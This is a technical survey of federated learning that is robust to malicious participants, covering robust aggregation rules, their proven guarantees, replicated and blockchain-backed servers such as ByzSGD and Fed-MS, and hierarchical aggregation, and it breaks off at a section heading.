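# Federated learning without a single server and its robustness to malicious participants

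## Training with one trusted server and what its robustness guarantee says

In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals train one machine-learning model together, each using its own data and sharing only its changes to the model. A central server usually collects these changes, averages them and sends the result back. Participants can send harmful changes, and everyone has to trust the server. Most research on malicious participants assumes that the server is honest. Other designs divide the server's work among several machines or among the participants themselves. These designs mostly reuse defences first built for a single server, so it helps to know what those defences guarantee and what they need from the server.

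### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging. The model is a vector of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to lower a loss, a measure of the model's errors. At the start of each round, the server sends the current parameters to a selection of the participants, or nodes. Each selected node trains its copy on its own data by repeatedly computing the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) on a small batch of examples and taking a small step the opposite way. It then uploads the resulting parameters. The server averages the parameters it receives, weighting a node that holds n_k of the n training examples by n_k/n, and the average becomes the next global model.

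If every node takes one step on all its data, averaging the models is equivalent to averaging the gradients. Much of the theory therefore deals with gradients, and "update" can mean either a model or a gradient. Nodes take extra local steps to reduce communication. In the 2016 experiments, these steps cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

Averaging parameters can also produce a poor model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images each. The average performed poorly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. In federated averaging, everyone starts each round from the same parameters because the server sends them all the same model.

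### Byzantine nodes and the failure of the mean

An honest node follows the protocol, while a Byzantine node may send anything. The name comes from a 1982 problem in which loyal generals must agree on a plan while traitors among them send false messages. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) contrasts Byzantine faults with the milder crash fault, where a machine works correctly until it stops. A temporary malfunction can have the same effect as malice, as *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) points out. Proofs nevertheless assume the worst case, as in the threat model of *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025), where the attackers know the whole system and work together.

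Suppose four honest nodes send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for a single parameter, and a Byzantine node sends 100. The honest updates average 1.0, but the mean of all five is 20.8. The median of all five is 1.0, and the mean after dropping the smallest and largest values is 1.03.

*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) observes that one Byzantine failure can completely skew the average. The attacker can even choose the result. Yang and colleagues show that if the honest updates sum to g and the attacker wants the average to be g′, it sends ng′ − g, where n is the number of nodes. To turn the average in the example into −5, the fifth node sends 5 × (−5) − 4 = −29. Unequal weights do not help, since *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no linear combination of the updates tolerates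 even one Byzantine node. The mean's breakdown point, the share of Byzantine participants at which its guarantee fails, is therefore 1/n, as *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) reports.

### Robust aggregation rules

A robust aggregation rule combines vectors so that the output stays near the average of the honest inputs even when some inputs are malicious. Let f be the largest number of Byzantine nodes the rule should withstand.

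The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the n values of each parameter, discards the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2f. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* and found that the trimmed mean achieves the best possible order of statistical error, while the median has an extra error term but needs weaker assumptions.

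Two other rules treat each update as a point in space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. It has no closed-form solution, so the server approximates it step by step. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours, usually n − f − 2 of them, and outputs the update with the lowest score. Both rules return 1.0 in the example. Krum compares every pair of updates, so its running time grows with n², whereas that of the coordinate-wise median grows with n.

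### The (f, κ) guarantee

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, gave these rules a common yardstick, and Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, still use it. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and every subset S that contains n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

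Here x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S. The left side is the rule's squared error, and the right side is the variance within S multiplied by κ, the robustness coefficient. The server has no list of which nodes are honest, so the inequality must hold for every subset that might be the honest one.

In the example, the four honest updates have a variance of 0.005. For n = 5 and f = 1, the trimmed mean has a proven κ of 2.67, so its squared error is at most 0.0133 and its output is within 0.115 of the honest average. The actual error is 0.033. The bound does not depend on the attacker's value of 100, and the attacker would gain nothing by sending a million instead.

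A rule can meet the definition only if f is below n/2. Suppose four nodes send 0, 0, 1 and 1, and two of them are Byzantine. If the first two are honest, the honest variance is zero, so the rule must output exactly 0. If the last two are honest, it must output exactly 1. No rule can do both, because the inputs are the same in each case. The same argument works whenever f is at least n/2.

A similar construction, with n − f zeros and f ones, shows that κ cannot be less than f/(n − 2f), even when most nodes are honest. The rule must output 0 because the zeros alone might be the honest set. But the honest set might instead include all the ones, in which case 0 is wrong by a known amount. Allouah and colleagues proved the coefficients below, using a version of Krum that counts n − f neighbours. The last three columns give their values for 17 nodes.

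| Rule | Proven κ, with r = f/(n − 2f) | f = 1 | f = 4 | f = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.43 | 3.9 | 432 |
| Coordinate-wise and geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.6 | 8.3 | 324 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.4 | 8.7 | 54 |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.07 | 0.44 | 8 |

These numbers are proven upper bounds, so Krum's smaller one at f = 8 does not mean it works better in practice. The guarantee becomes very weak for every rule as f approaches half the number of nodes. With a single attacker, only the trimmed mean has a small coefficient. For example, suppose half of the honest nodes send −1 and the other half send 1, so their average is 0. One Byzantine node that also sends 1 moves the median to 1, however many honest nodes there are, while the trimmed mean stays close to 0 if there are many nodes.

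### The error that heterogeneity leaves

Allouah and colleagues then extended the guarantee from one aggregation to a whole training run. The constant ζ² measures heterogeneity, the difference between honest nodes' data, as an upper bound on the average squared distance between the honest nodes' gradients and their average. After T rounds of gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule, the squared length of the honest average gradient, which is zero at an optimum, is at most 4κζ² plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. Longer training therefore cannot bring this bound below 4κζ².

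Better rules can reduce κ, but they cannot remove the error. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, explain why with the example of a node whose update looks nothing like the others. The update may be an attack, which the server should ignore, or it may come from the one hospital that treats a rare disease and hold information that the other nodes lack. The server can't tell these cases apart because it receives the same vector in both. The paper proves that, for any algorithm and any running time, the squared gradient in the worst case stays at least of order δζ², where δ is the Byzantine share f/n. A rule whose κ is of order f/n matches that limit.

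Robust aggregation rules can lose accuracy even when there is no attacker. A 2020 study tested this on handwritten digits, with some classes much rarer than others and the data split unevenly over 20 honest nodes. The plain mean reached 98.75% accuracy and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%, because the model trained with the median learned the common digits but not the rare ones. The study also introduced an attack called "mimic", in which all Byzantine nodes copy one honest node and so give its data too much influence. No filter can single out the copies, because they are copies of a genuine update. With 5 Byzantine nodes out of 25, Krum reached 90% accuracy on evenly distributed data and 37% on uneven data.

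One remedy is to mix the updates before filtering them. Karimireddy and colleagues average the updates in small random groups, which they call bucketing. *Fixing by Mixing* uses nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting the update itself. In the 2023 tests, with 17 nodes, 4 of them Byzantine, and digit data split very unevenly across the nodes, mixing raised Krum's accuracy under the worst of five attacks from 10% to 70%. Training without attackers reached 98%.

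Wang and colleagues note limits to both methods. Groups of two can lower a breakdown point from one half to one quarter, since each Byzantine node may spoil a different group. The proven coefficient for nearest-neighbour mixing is better than that of the plain rule only when the Byzantine share δ is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth. The share in the 2023 tests was almost one quarter, so mixing evidently helps even where the worst-case bound does not guarantee an improvement.

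Heterogeneity can also lower the breakdown point. A fixed ζ² assumes that the spread of honest gradients stays bounded for all model parameters, which fails even for linear regression. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one parameter θ and two nodes, whose gradients are θ and 0. Their spread is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. The paper therefore allows a spread of up to ζ² + B²‖∇L‖², where ∇L is the average honest gradient. Under this assumption, even with a trusted server, no algorithm has a useful guarantee once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²). This threshold is at most one half, when B = 0, and falls to one quarter when B² = 2. Below the threshold, the unavoidable error is of order fζ²/(n − (2 + B²)f).

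A model with enough parameters may fit every honest node's data at once. All honest gradients then vanish at the same optimum, ζ² is zero, and an attacker's update stands out increasingly as training goes on. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then drive the gradient to zero despite the attackers, provided B² is small enough relative to 1/δ.

Researchers have recently accepted the one-half limit and tried to reduce the error when fewer than half the nodes are malicious. Wang and colleagues studied centred clipping, a rule that shortens any update lying further than a radius τ from a reference point. They proved that its breakdown point is one half, but also that distant outliers still bias the result, and that this bias grows with heterogeneity and the Byzantine share. Their own rule ignores updates beyond τ. The proof sets τ from the true honest average and variance, which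 a real server has to estimate. Parsa and colleagues instead learn a weight for each node together with the model and force some weights to zero. This worked better than the rival methods on digit data with 200 nodes, 40% of them malicious, but it needs two exchanges with the nodes in every training step.

### Small attacks and local momentum

Two attacks have become standard tests. In the attack named after *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the attackers send the mean of the honest updates, shifted in every parameter by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation, so that their updates look like ordinary noise. In inner-product manipulation, from *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019), they send a negative multiple of the honest mean, so that the combined update may point the wrong way and raise the loss.

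The second attack shows that an output can be close to the honest average without being useful. If the honest average is 0.1 and honest updates typically differ from it by 1, an output of −0.1 is very close under the (f, κ) inequality but still moves the model in the wrong direction. Xie and colleagues used this kind of manipulation to break both the coordinate-wise median and Krum.

Small biases do most harm when attackers repeat them. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that any rule that uses only the current round's gradients can be left with a permanent error proportional to δσ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in honest gradients, even if all nodes draw on the same data. Their remedy is local momentum, in which each honest node sends a running average of its gradients, m_t = βm_{t−1} + (1 − β)g_t, instead of its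 latest gradient g_t. With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten gradients. Averaging cancels most of the honest noise but not a bias repeated in the same direction every round, so the rule can then detect the bias.

Local momentum does not reduce the error from heterogeneity, because a node's unusual data biases its gradients in the same direction every round. Local momentum also requires the set of Byzantine nodes to stay fixed. If different nodes could turn Byzantine in each round, every algorithm would have the permanent error, even those with memory.

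### What the server supplies unnoticed

McMahan and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that participants must trust the server to some extent. The robustness theorems depend on the server to perform at least four tasks, which their formulas hardly show.

The server sends the same model to every node, so all honest gradients are computed at the same parameters and differ only because of data and noise. If the nodes held different models, their differences would add to the variance on the right side of the (f, κ) inequality, which would allow attackers to cause a larger error in the aggregate. A node that reports only to the server also cannot equivocate, meaning send different messages to recipients who should all receive the same one.

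The server receives every update. The condition f < n/2 applies to the updates that the rule receives, and an honest majority among all nodes does not guarantee one in a sample, so Li and colleagues had every node take part in every round of their experiments. With ten nodes, four of them Byzantine, a random draw of three has a Byzantine majority one time in three. A machine that only receives updates from the same few neighbours keeps one such draw throughout training.

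The server controls who joins. An attacker who could add nodes at will could exceed any bound on f. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one attacker joins under many false identities. Local momentum also requires participants to keep the same identities from round to round.

Finally, every theorem above assumes that the server applies the chosen rule to the vectors it received and broadcasts the true result. If the server sends out a model of its own choosing, even the best rule fails, though all the nodes may be honest. The nodes also trust the server with their privacy. McMahan and colleagues warn that in a simple model that counts words, a gradient can reveal exactly which words a user typed.

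Each alternative to the single server gives up some of these services. Replicated servers can all still receive every update and check who joins, but any replica's arithmetic may be wrong, and their models may diverge. In a hierarchy, edge servers each combine the updates of one group of nodes and report to a higher level. The top server no longer sees individual updates and depends on the edge servers' arithmetic. Servers that use secret sharing receive each update in pieces that reveal nothing on their own, so they cannot read the updates as the ordinary filtering rules require. Peers that communicate only with one another can lose all four services. Each keeps its own model, receives messages only from its neighbours and does its own arithmetic, and in an open network nobody checks who joins.

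## Replicated servers that may themselves be malicious

The obvious way to avoid depending on one server is to run several copies of it. Crashes are then easy to handle because the clients (the nodes that hold the data and train on it) can switch to another copy when one stops responding. A Byzantine copy is harder to handle because it keeps responding and may send each client a different model.

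### Keeping the copies identical

The classical way to tolerate malicious servers is state machine replication. Every copy of the server, or replica, starts in the same state and applies the same operations in the same order, so all honest replicas give the same answer. If at most f replicas are Byzantine, a client can trust any answer that f + 1 replicas give, since at least one of those replicas is honest. The replicas agree on the order of operations by running a consensus protocol, in which they exchange messages until all honest replicas have committed to the same next operation.

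*Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) rejects state machine replication as impractical for training because it adds traffic to the network, which is usually the bottleneck already. An operation in a payment ledger typically takes up a few hundred bytes, while one in training involves a set of gradients, each as large as the model. The largest model in the paper has 63 million parameters, which makes each gradient 239 megabytes. With 20 clients each sending one gradient, a single server receives 4.8 gigabytes per step. Six replicas receive 28.7 gigabytes between them, and consensus adds further exchanges of gradients and models. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) raises another objection, that the method also needs replicated clients that compute on the same batch of data,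 which is a problem when the data are private.

However, training does not need identical replicas. Gradients computed on small batches are already noisy, and a slightly different model can be just as accurate. Both papers therefore let the honest servers' models drift apart a little and periodically bring them back together.

### ByzSGD step by step

ByzSGD, the algorithm in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, has several servers and several clients, and some of each may be Byzantine. All honest machines start from the same random parameters. A training step then runs as follows:

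1. Every server sends its current model to every client.
2. Each client waits for a set number of models, takes their coordinate-wise median and computes a gradient at that point on a batch of its own data.
3. The client sends this gradient to all servers.
4. Each server waits for a set number of gradients, combines them by minimum-diameter averaging and updates its own model.

Minimum-diameter averaging compares every group of n − f gradients among the n received. It picks the group whose two most distant members are closest together and averages it. Given 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, with f = 1, it drops the 100 and returns 1.0. The number of groups can grow exponentially. With 20 gradients and f = 8, there are 125,970.

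The servers repeat these steps without talking to one another, in what the paper calls the scatter phase, and their models drift apart. One cause is timing, since the first gradients to reach one server may not be the first to reach another. Another is equivocation, in which a Byzantine client sends different gradients to different servers. Suppose the four honest gradients are again 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a Byzantine client sends 1.15 to one server and 0.85 to another. Although both servers follow the protocol, the first finds its tightest group at the upper end and computes 1.0625, while the second computes 0.9375.

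The gather phase begins after T steps. Each server sends its model to all the others, waits for a set number of models and replaces its own with their coordinate-wise median. The theory sets T to 1/(3lη₁), where η₁ is the initial learning rate (the step size) and l limits how quickly the gradient can change as the model changes. In the experiments T was 333, so the servers rarely communicated with one another.

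Replication protects the model against a malicious server, but it also means more machines can read the updates, because every server receives every client's gradient.

### How many messages to wait for

An honest machine can't wait for every message, because a Byzantine sender may stay silent forever. If message delays have no limit, the machine also can't tell a silent Byzantine sender from a slow honest one. With n senders, f of them Byzantine, it can therefore count on receiving only n − f messages. The f missing senders may all be honest but slow, in which case f of the messages that arrived are Byzantine. For honest messages to form a majority, n − f must be at least 2f + 1, which means n must be at least 3f + 1.

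A system with ten clients can tolerate three Byzantine ones. Each server waits for seven gradients, of which at least four are honest. With nine clients, it could wait for at most six, and half of those might be malicious.

For this reason, ByzSGD needs at least 3f + 1 clients, where f is the number of Byzantine clients. It also needs at least 3f + 2 servers, where f is instead the number of Byzantine servers. The additional server stops attackers from holding an honest server at the edge of the honest range. Suppose a server waits for three models, and the two honest ones have values of 0 and 1 for some parameter. If the Byzantine server sends −100, the median is 0, the lowest honest value. If the server also waits for a third honest model, with a value of 0.5, the median is the midpoint of 0 and 0.5, which is inside the honest range. A receiver must therefore wait for at least 2f + 2 models.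 An appendix of the paper lists 3f + 1 servers, but with that many, 2f + 2 models might never arrive.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a tolerance of one third as optimal when message delays have no limit. They also assume that every machine can verify who sent a message, so an attacker cannot pose as several servers.

### Why the medians pull the models together

The proof measures drift as the gap between the largest and smallest values that honest servers hold for each parameter, summed over all parameters. Most of the models that each server collects in the gather phase come from honest servers, so every median lies between two honest values. The total gap therefore cannot grow in this exchange, whatever the Byzantine servers send.

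The gap between honest servers can stay the same, though. With five servers, one of them Byzantine, the honest ones might hold 0, 0, 1 and 1 for some parameter. Each waits for four values, including its own. The two servers at 0 might receive both zeros, a single 1 and the attacker's −100, while the two at 1 receive both ones, a single 0 and the attacker's +100. The medians are then 0 and 1 again. But if all four honest servers receive both zeros, a single 1 and the attacker's value, every median lies between 0 and 0.5, so the gap has at least halved.

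For this reason, ByzSGD's proof assumes that each combination of honest messages has some minimum probability of arriving first. At least one combination shrinks the gap for a given parameter to three quarters of its size or less, so the total gap shrinks on average. The attacker is weaker than in the usual worst-case model of an asynchronous network, where it chooses the order of delivery. ByzSGD's attacker may read all traffic and silence its own machines, but it may not schedule honest messages. The honest servers also must not stay cut off from one another forever.

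Between exchanges, training pushes the models apart again. El-Mhamdi and colleagues combine the two effects in one inequality, where Δ is the total gap, η the learning rate and m a number below 1:

E[Δ_{t+1}] ≤ (m + Aη_t)Δ_t + Bη_t

The constant A arises because clients starting from different models compute different gradients, and B comes from noise in the gradients. If the learning rate stayed fixed and small, the bound would level off at Bη/(1 − m − Aη), so the servers' models would keep differing slightly. ByzSGD lowers the learning rate towards zero, and the expected gap between the models also goes to zero.

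### What the theorem assumes about data

The main theorem states that the gradient at every honest server tends to zero. It assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which makes the heterogeneity ζ² zero. The paper's motivating example is a hospital or bank that trains one model across its branches, but branches often serve different people, so their data may be distributed differently. Training on such data without central servers is one of the paper's open questions.

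The proof also requires the standard deviation of honest gradients to stay below (n − f)/(2f) times the length of the true gradient, where n is the number of clients and f is the number that are Byzantine. With ten clients, three of them Byzantine, the factor is 1.17. Near an optimum the true gradient approaches zero while the noise from small batches usually doesn't, so this condition eventually fails. The proof further assumes that the gradient stays above a fixed positive level, which contradicts the theorem's conclusion. The result is better read as a guarantee of progress until the gradient is about as small as the noise. El-Mhamdi and colleagues likewise write, in discussing their experiments, that minimum-diameter averaging leads only to a region around the optimum. This rule uses only the current step's gradients, and Karimireddy, He and Jaggi showed that such rules can leave a permanent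 error.

### What ByzSGD cost in 2019

El-Mhamdi and colleagues built ByzSGD on the machine-learning framework TensorFlow and ran it on up to 20 clients and six servers. They mostly trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes. With no attackers, ByzSGD lost about 5% in final accuracy. Plain TensorFlow reached 60% accuracy in 268 seconds, about 32% faster than the slowest version of ByzSGD.

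The overhead in throughput, the number of model updates per second, was much larger for some networks. It ranged from 28% to 220% without a limit on message delays, and from 24% to 176% with one. Throughput can't fall by more than 100%, so these figures presumably measure the extra time per update. An overhead of 220% would then mean an update took 3.2 times as long.

Malicious clients did more visible damage than the malicious server. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, accuracy clearly began to fall once more than 20% of the clients were Byzantine. With eight Byzantine clients, the maximum in that test, it fell from 67% to around 40%. By then the honest gradients were noisier than minimum-diameter averaging allows. Larger batches, which reduce the noise, made training more robust.

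The server tests used six servers, one of them Byzantine, which is the most the 3f + 2 condition permits. In separate runs, the Byzantine server reversed the model's sign, set a random tenth of the parameters to zero, replaced the parameters with random numbers, or multiplied them by 1.035. Training reached high accuracy in all four cases. None of these attacks tried to keep the honest servers apart by equivocating, the behavior that the contraction proof mainly addresses.

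### What a limit on delays saves

If every honest message arrives within a known time, a machine can wait that long and treat any machine it hasn't heard from as faulty. A server then receives all the honest gradients, so 2f + 1 clients are enough.

With a known limit, a client can also download one model per step instead of one from nearly every server. It estimates the next model by applying its latest gradient to its current model. It then downloads a model from one server, moving through the servers in turn, and tests it in two ways. The first test divides the change in the client's gradient by the distance between its old model and its estimate of the new one. The client rejects the downloaded model if this ratio is unusually high compared with those from earlier steps. The second test limits the distance between the downloaded model and the client's estimate, because a Byzantine server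 could pass the first test with a carefully built model that is far from all honest ones. After a rejection, the client tries the next server. Every T steps, it downloads models from all the servers and takes a median.

ByzSGD's filters can reduce model downloads, but they require more servers than taking a median over all servers' models. To tolerate f Byzantine servers, the first test needs more than 3f servers because attackers can insert misleading ratios into the history it relies on, while the median needs only more than 2f. With one Byzantine server and 20 clients, the filters require five servers but can work with 20 model downloads per step, whereas the median requires three servers but 60 downloads.

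LiuBei, the algorithm in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, uses the same filters. A client needs to download at most f + 1 models per step, since at most f servers can send it a bad one. LiuBei took about 24% longer to converge than plain TensorFlow. Its throughput was 70% higher than that of GuanYu, an earlier algorithm that assumes no limit on delays and has clients contact a majority of the servers in every step.

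Both tests depend on clients having similar data. A client with unusual data predicts a different next model from the one an honest server computes from everyone's gradients, so it may reject honest models or need limits so loose that malicious ones pass.

### Garfield and the price of communication

*Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* tested one algorithm. *Garfield* (Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020) turned the approach into a software library for the machine-learning frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch. TensorFlow normally gives all machines one shared description of the computation, which a Byzantine machine can use to run code on honest ones. Garfield closes this security hole by giving each machine its own copy, which uses more memory.

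A developer can build a replicated server from two basic commands, one that collects gradients from clients and one that collects models from other servers. Both take the number of replies to wait for as an argument. In the example with several servers, each server collects gradients, combines them with a robust aggregation rule and updates its model. It then collects the other servers' models, applies a robust aggregation rule to them and updates its model again. The servers exchange models in every step, unlike in ByzSGD.

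A rule that needs q inputs requires q + f machines when delays have no limit, because f of them may never respond.

| Rule | Inputs needed | Machines for f = 3, delays limited | Machines for f = 3, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 2f + 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 2f + 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum | 2f + 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Bulyan | 4f + 3 | 15 | 18 |

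Bulyan repeatedly applies another rule, such as Multi-Krum, to select gradients and then averages those closest to their median. Guerraoui and colleagues recommend it for models with millions of parameters and strong attackers. Their TensorFlow experiments used it with 18 clients, the minimum needed to tolerate up to three Byzantine clients.

Protecting against Byzantine servers as well as clients added 53% more overhead than protecting against clients alone. Communication accounted for more than 75% of the total overhead and the robust aggregation rules for only 11%, so a faster rule would reduce it only slightly. Accuracy fell by up to 10% compared with unprotected training, whereas a version that tolerated only crashes lost none.

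### Fed-MS: clients that filter the servers

Each ByzSGD server keeps its own model from step to step, and the servers must prevent these models from diverging. *Fed-MS* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by having its servers store nothing between steps. It considers a wireless network with outdoor servers, which attackers can reach more easily than servers in a data centre.

In each round, every client trains its model for a few steps and uploads it to one randomly chosen server. Each server takes the plain average of the models it receives and sends the result to all clients. If B of the P servers may be Byzantine, each client takes the coordinate-wise trimmed mean of the P models it receives, dropping the B largest and B smallest values in each coordinate, and starts the next round from the resulting model.

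Random uploading keeps the number of uploads the same as with one server, but each client still downloads from every server. With 50 clients and ten servers, a round takes 50 uploads and 500 downloads, compared with 50 of each for a single server. A client that chooses a Byzantine server also contributes nothing reliable in that round, although it will probably choose an honest one in the next.

Qi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, ten servers and MobileNet V2, an image-recognition network designed for phones. Two servers were Byzantine. In different runs they added noise to their averages, sent random values, moved the model in the opposite direction to training, or sent the model from two rounds earlier. With the filter, accuracy reached 73% to 76% after 60 epochs. Without it, accuracy under the most damaging attacks was about 10%, the same as random guessing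 among ten classes.

The filter only works if clients discard enough values. When they discarded one value at each end although two servers were Byzantine, accuracy stayed below 20% under the random and reversing attacks. Clients therefore need a good upper estimate of B. Uneven data reduced accuracy less, to about 70% on the most uneven split, roughly eight points below the nearly even one. All four attacks were fairly crude, and none used values inside the honest range to bias the trimmed mean, as the attack from *A Little Is Enough* does.

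The theory covers strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single optimum. Qi and colleagues present a proof that the excess loss falls in proportion to 1/T over T training rounds. Byzantine servers raise the bound through the factor 4P/(P − 2B)², where P is the number of servers and B is the number that are Byzantine. With ten servers, the factor is 0.4 when none is Byzantine, 1.1 when two are, 2.5 when three are, 10 when four are, and infinite when five are.

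However, the proof has a gap. It adds up squared errors as if the filter's output were unbiased, although Qi and colleagues themselves call it biased. For example, if half of the clients' data favour a parameter value of −1 and the other half favour 1, the best common value is 0. The honest servers' averages differ slightly because each server receives updates from different clients. If two Byzantine servers always send huge values, every client drops those two and the two lowest honest averages, which biases the result upwards in every round. Lowering the learning rate shrinks this bias, but it also shrinks each training step back towards 0. The two balance at a value above 0, so heterogeneity leaves an error that longer training doesn't remove, much as it does when Byzantine clients send updates to one trusted server.

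### Why Fed-MS tolerates nearly half and ByzSGD only a third

Fed-MS works with any minority of Byzantine servers because its rounds are synchronised. Each client receives models from all P servers before it filters them, so if most servers are honest, most of the models are too. With seven servers, three may be Byzantine, whereas ByzSGD's condition allows only one. If delays had no limit, a client could wait for only four of the seven models, and three of those might be malicious.

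ByzSGD's synchronous variant still needs 3f + 2 servers, because its clients usually look at one model at a time and judge it by its history. A limit on delays therefore raises the tolerable share of Byzantine servers to one half only if clients also download every server's model.

Fed-MS assumes that all clients are honest. Its servers use the plain mean, so a single Byzantine client can spoil the average of whichever server it picks. If two of the ten servers are Byzantine and three Byzantine clients pick three different honest servers, half of the models each client receives are bad. Replacing the mean with a robust aggregation rule would help only partly, because each server receives only about five uploads. If 10 of the 50 clients are Byzantine, a random draw of five has a Byzantine majority about one time in 20. Qi and colleagues left the combination of Byzantine clients and servers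 to future work.

### Malicious clients and servers together

Recent schemes against "untrusted" servers often address a milder threat than malicious servers. *DP2Guard* (2025) tolerates up to half of the clients being malicious, but it assumes that its two servers follow the protocol and do not collude, though they may try to learn private information from what they receive. *EIFL* (2026) notes that existing filters against malicious clients typically assume a reliable server.

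*Fantastyc* (Boitier, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2024) handles both kinds of attacker by returning to consensus, but only on a small amount of data. It uses a blockchain, a shared ledger to which many machines add records in an agreed order. Many earlier designs stored whole models or updates on the blockchain, which restricted them to small models. Biscotti, for example, could handle thousands of parameters rather than millions. Fantastyc stores only signatures and hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anything in the data changes.

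Each client selected for a round sends its update to all servers. A server checks that the sender belongs to the round, puts the update into a separate storage system and signs the update's hash. Once f + 1 servers have signed, at least one honest server has checked and stored the update. When a server has gathered enough signed hashes, it writes a list of them to the blockchain. The first valid list fixes the round's inputs, and servers fetch from storage any updates they missed.

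All honest servers then apply the same robust aggregation rule, such as the coordinate-wise median, to the same updates. Their results can differ slightly because computers round numbers differently. With 500,000 parameters, Boitier and colleagues saw results differ as early as the third decimal place. A server therefore signs another server's model when the two models are close enough, and clients accept a model with f + 1 signatures.

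Agreeing on the inputs reduces the number of servers needed to tolerate f malicious ones from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1. If the servers used different sets of updates, their honest results would differ, and clients would have to wait for n − f models and filter them, which works only if fewer than a third of the servers are malicious. With common inputs, f + 1 matching signatures are enough, and 2f + 1 servers always include f + 1 honest ones. Storage needs only f + 1 machines, since a single honest one can supply the data and anyone can check it against the hash.

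The limit on malicious clients comes from the aggregation rule. The median needs at least 2f + 1 updates, where f now counts Byzantine clients. Since those clients may send nothing, each round must select at least 3f + 1 clients to guarantee 2f + 1 updates, as in ByzSGD.

The tolerance for rounding lets a Byzantine server shift every parameter by slightly less than the permitted difference and still collect signatures, so the model's owner must set that difference carefully. The servers' improved threshold also depends on a working blockchain. *DP2Guard* also uses a blockchain and assumes that more than two thirds of the machines running it are honest, which is a standard assumption for blockchains whose members need permission to join. In such a system, up to half of the servers that do the arithmetic may be malicious, but fewer than a third of the machines that agree on its inputs may be.

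## How robustness thresholds combine in a hierarchy of aggregators

In a hierarchy, edge servers divide the work by area, whereas replicated servers all do the same work. A cloud server then combines the edge servers' results. Training becomes faster because most messages travel only a short distance. The hierarchy also changes how many malicious clients the system can tolerate, since an attacker no longer needs to control a majority of all clients.

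### Several edge rounds for each cloud round

In *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced HierFAVG, which adds a level of edge servers to federated averaging. Each client takes *a* steps of gradient descent on its own data and sends its model to its edge server, which averages the models of its group and sends the average back. After *b* of these rounds, the cloud averages the edge servers' models and sends the result to everyone. Each client therefore takes *a* × *b* steps between exchanges with the cloud. If *b* = 1, HierFAVG is the same as ordinary federated averaging.

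Liu and colleagues simulated 50 clients and five edge servers on handwritten digits, assuming that a message to the cloud takes ten times as long as one to an edge server. Clients always took 60 steps between cloud exchanges. Training took 386 seconds to reach 85% accuracy with no edge rounds in between, and 98 seconds with ten edge rounds of six steps each. Frequent averaging stops the models in a group from drifting apart, so the clients need fewer steps overall. Their energy use fell from 29.4 joules to 10.1 with four edge rounds but rose to 19 with ten, because each edge round requires a transmission.

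How long clients can go without contacting the cloud depends on how the data are spread. The paper's error bound has two parts. One comes from differences between groups and grows exponentially with both a and b. The other comes from differences between clients in the same group and grows exponentially with a but only quadratically with b. Cloud exchanges can therefore be rarer if every group has a similar mix of data. In the simulation, each client held images of a single digit. In the 98-second run, the ten clients in each group covered all ten digits. When each group covered only five digits, the same schedule took 148 seconds.

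HierFAVG uses the plain mean at both levels, so one malicious client can ruin the model. That client can also influence its group b times before the group sends anything to the cloud.

### Why the thresholds multiply

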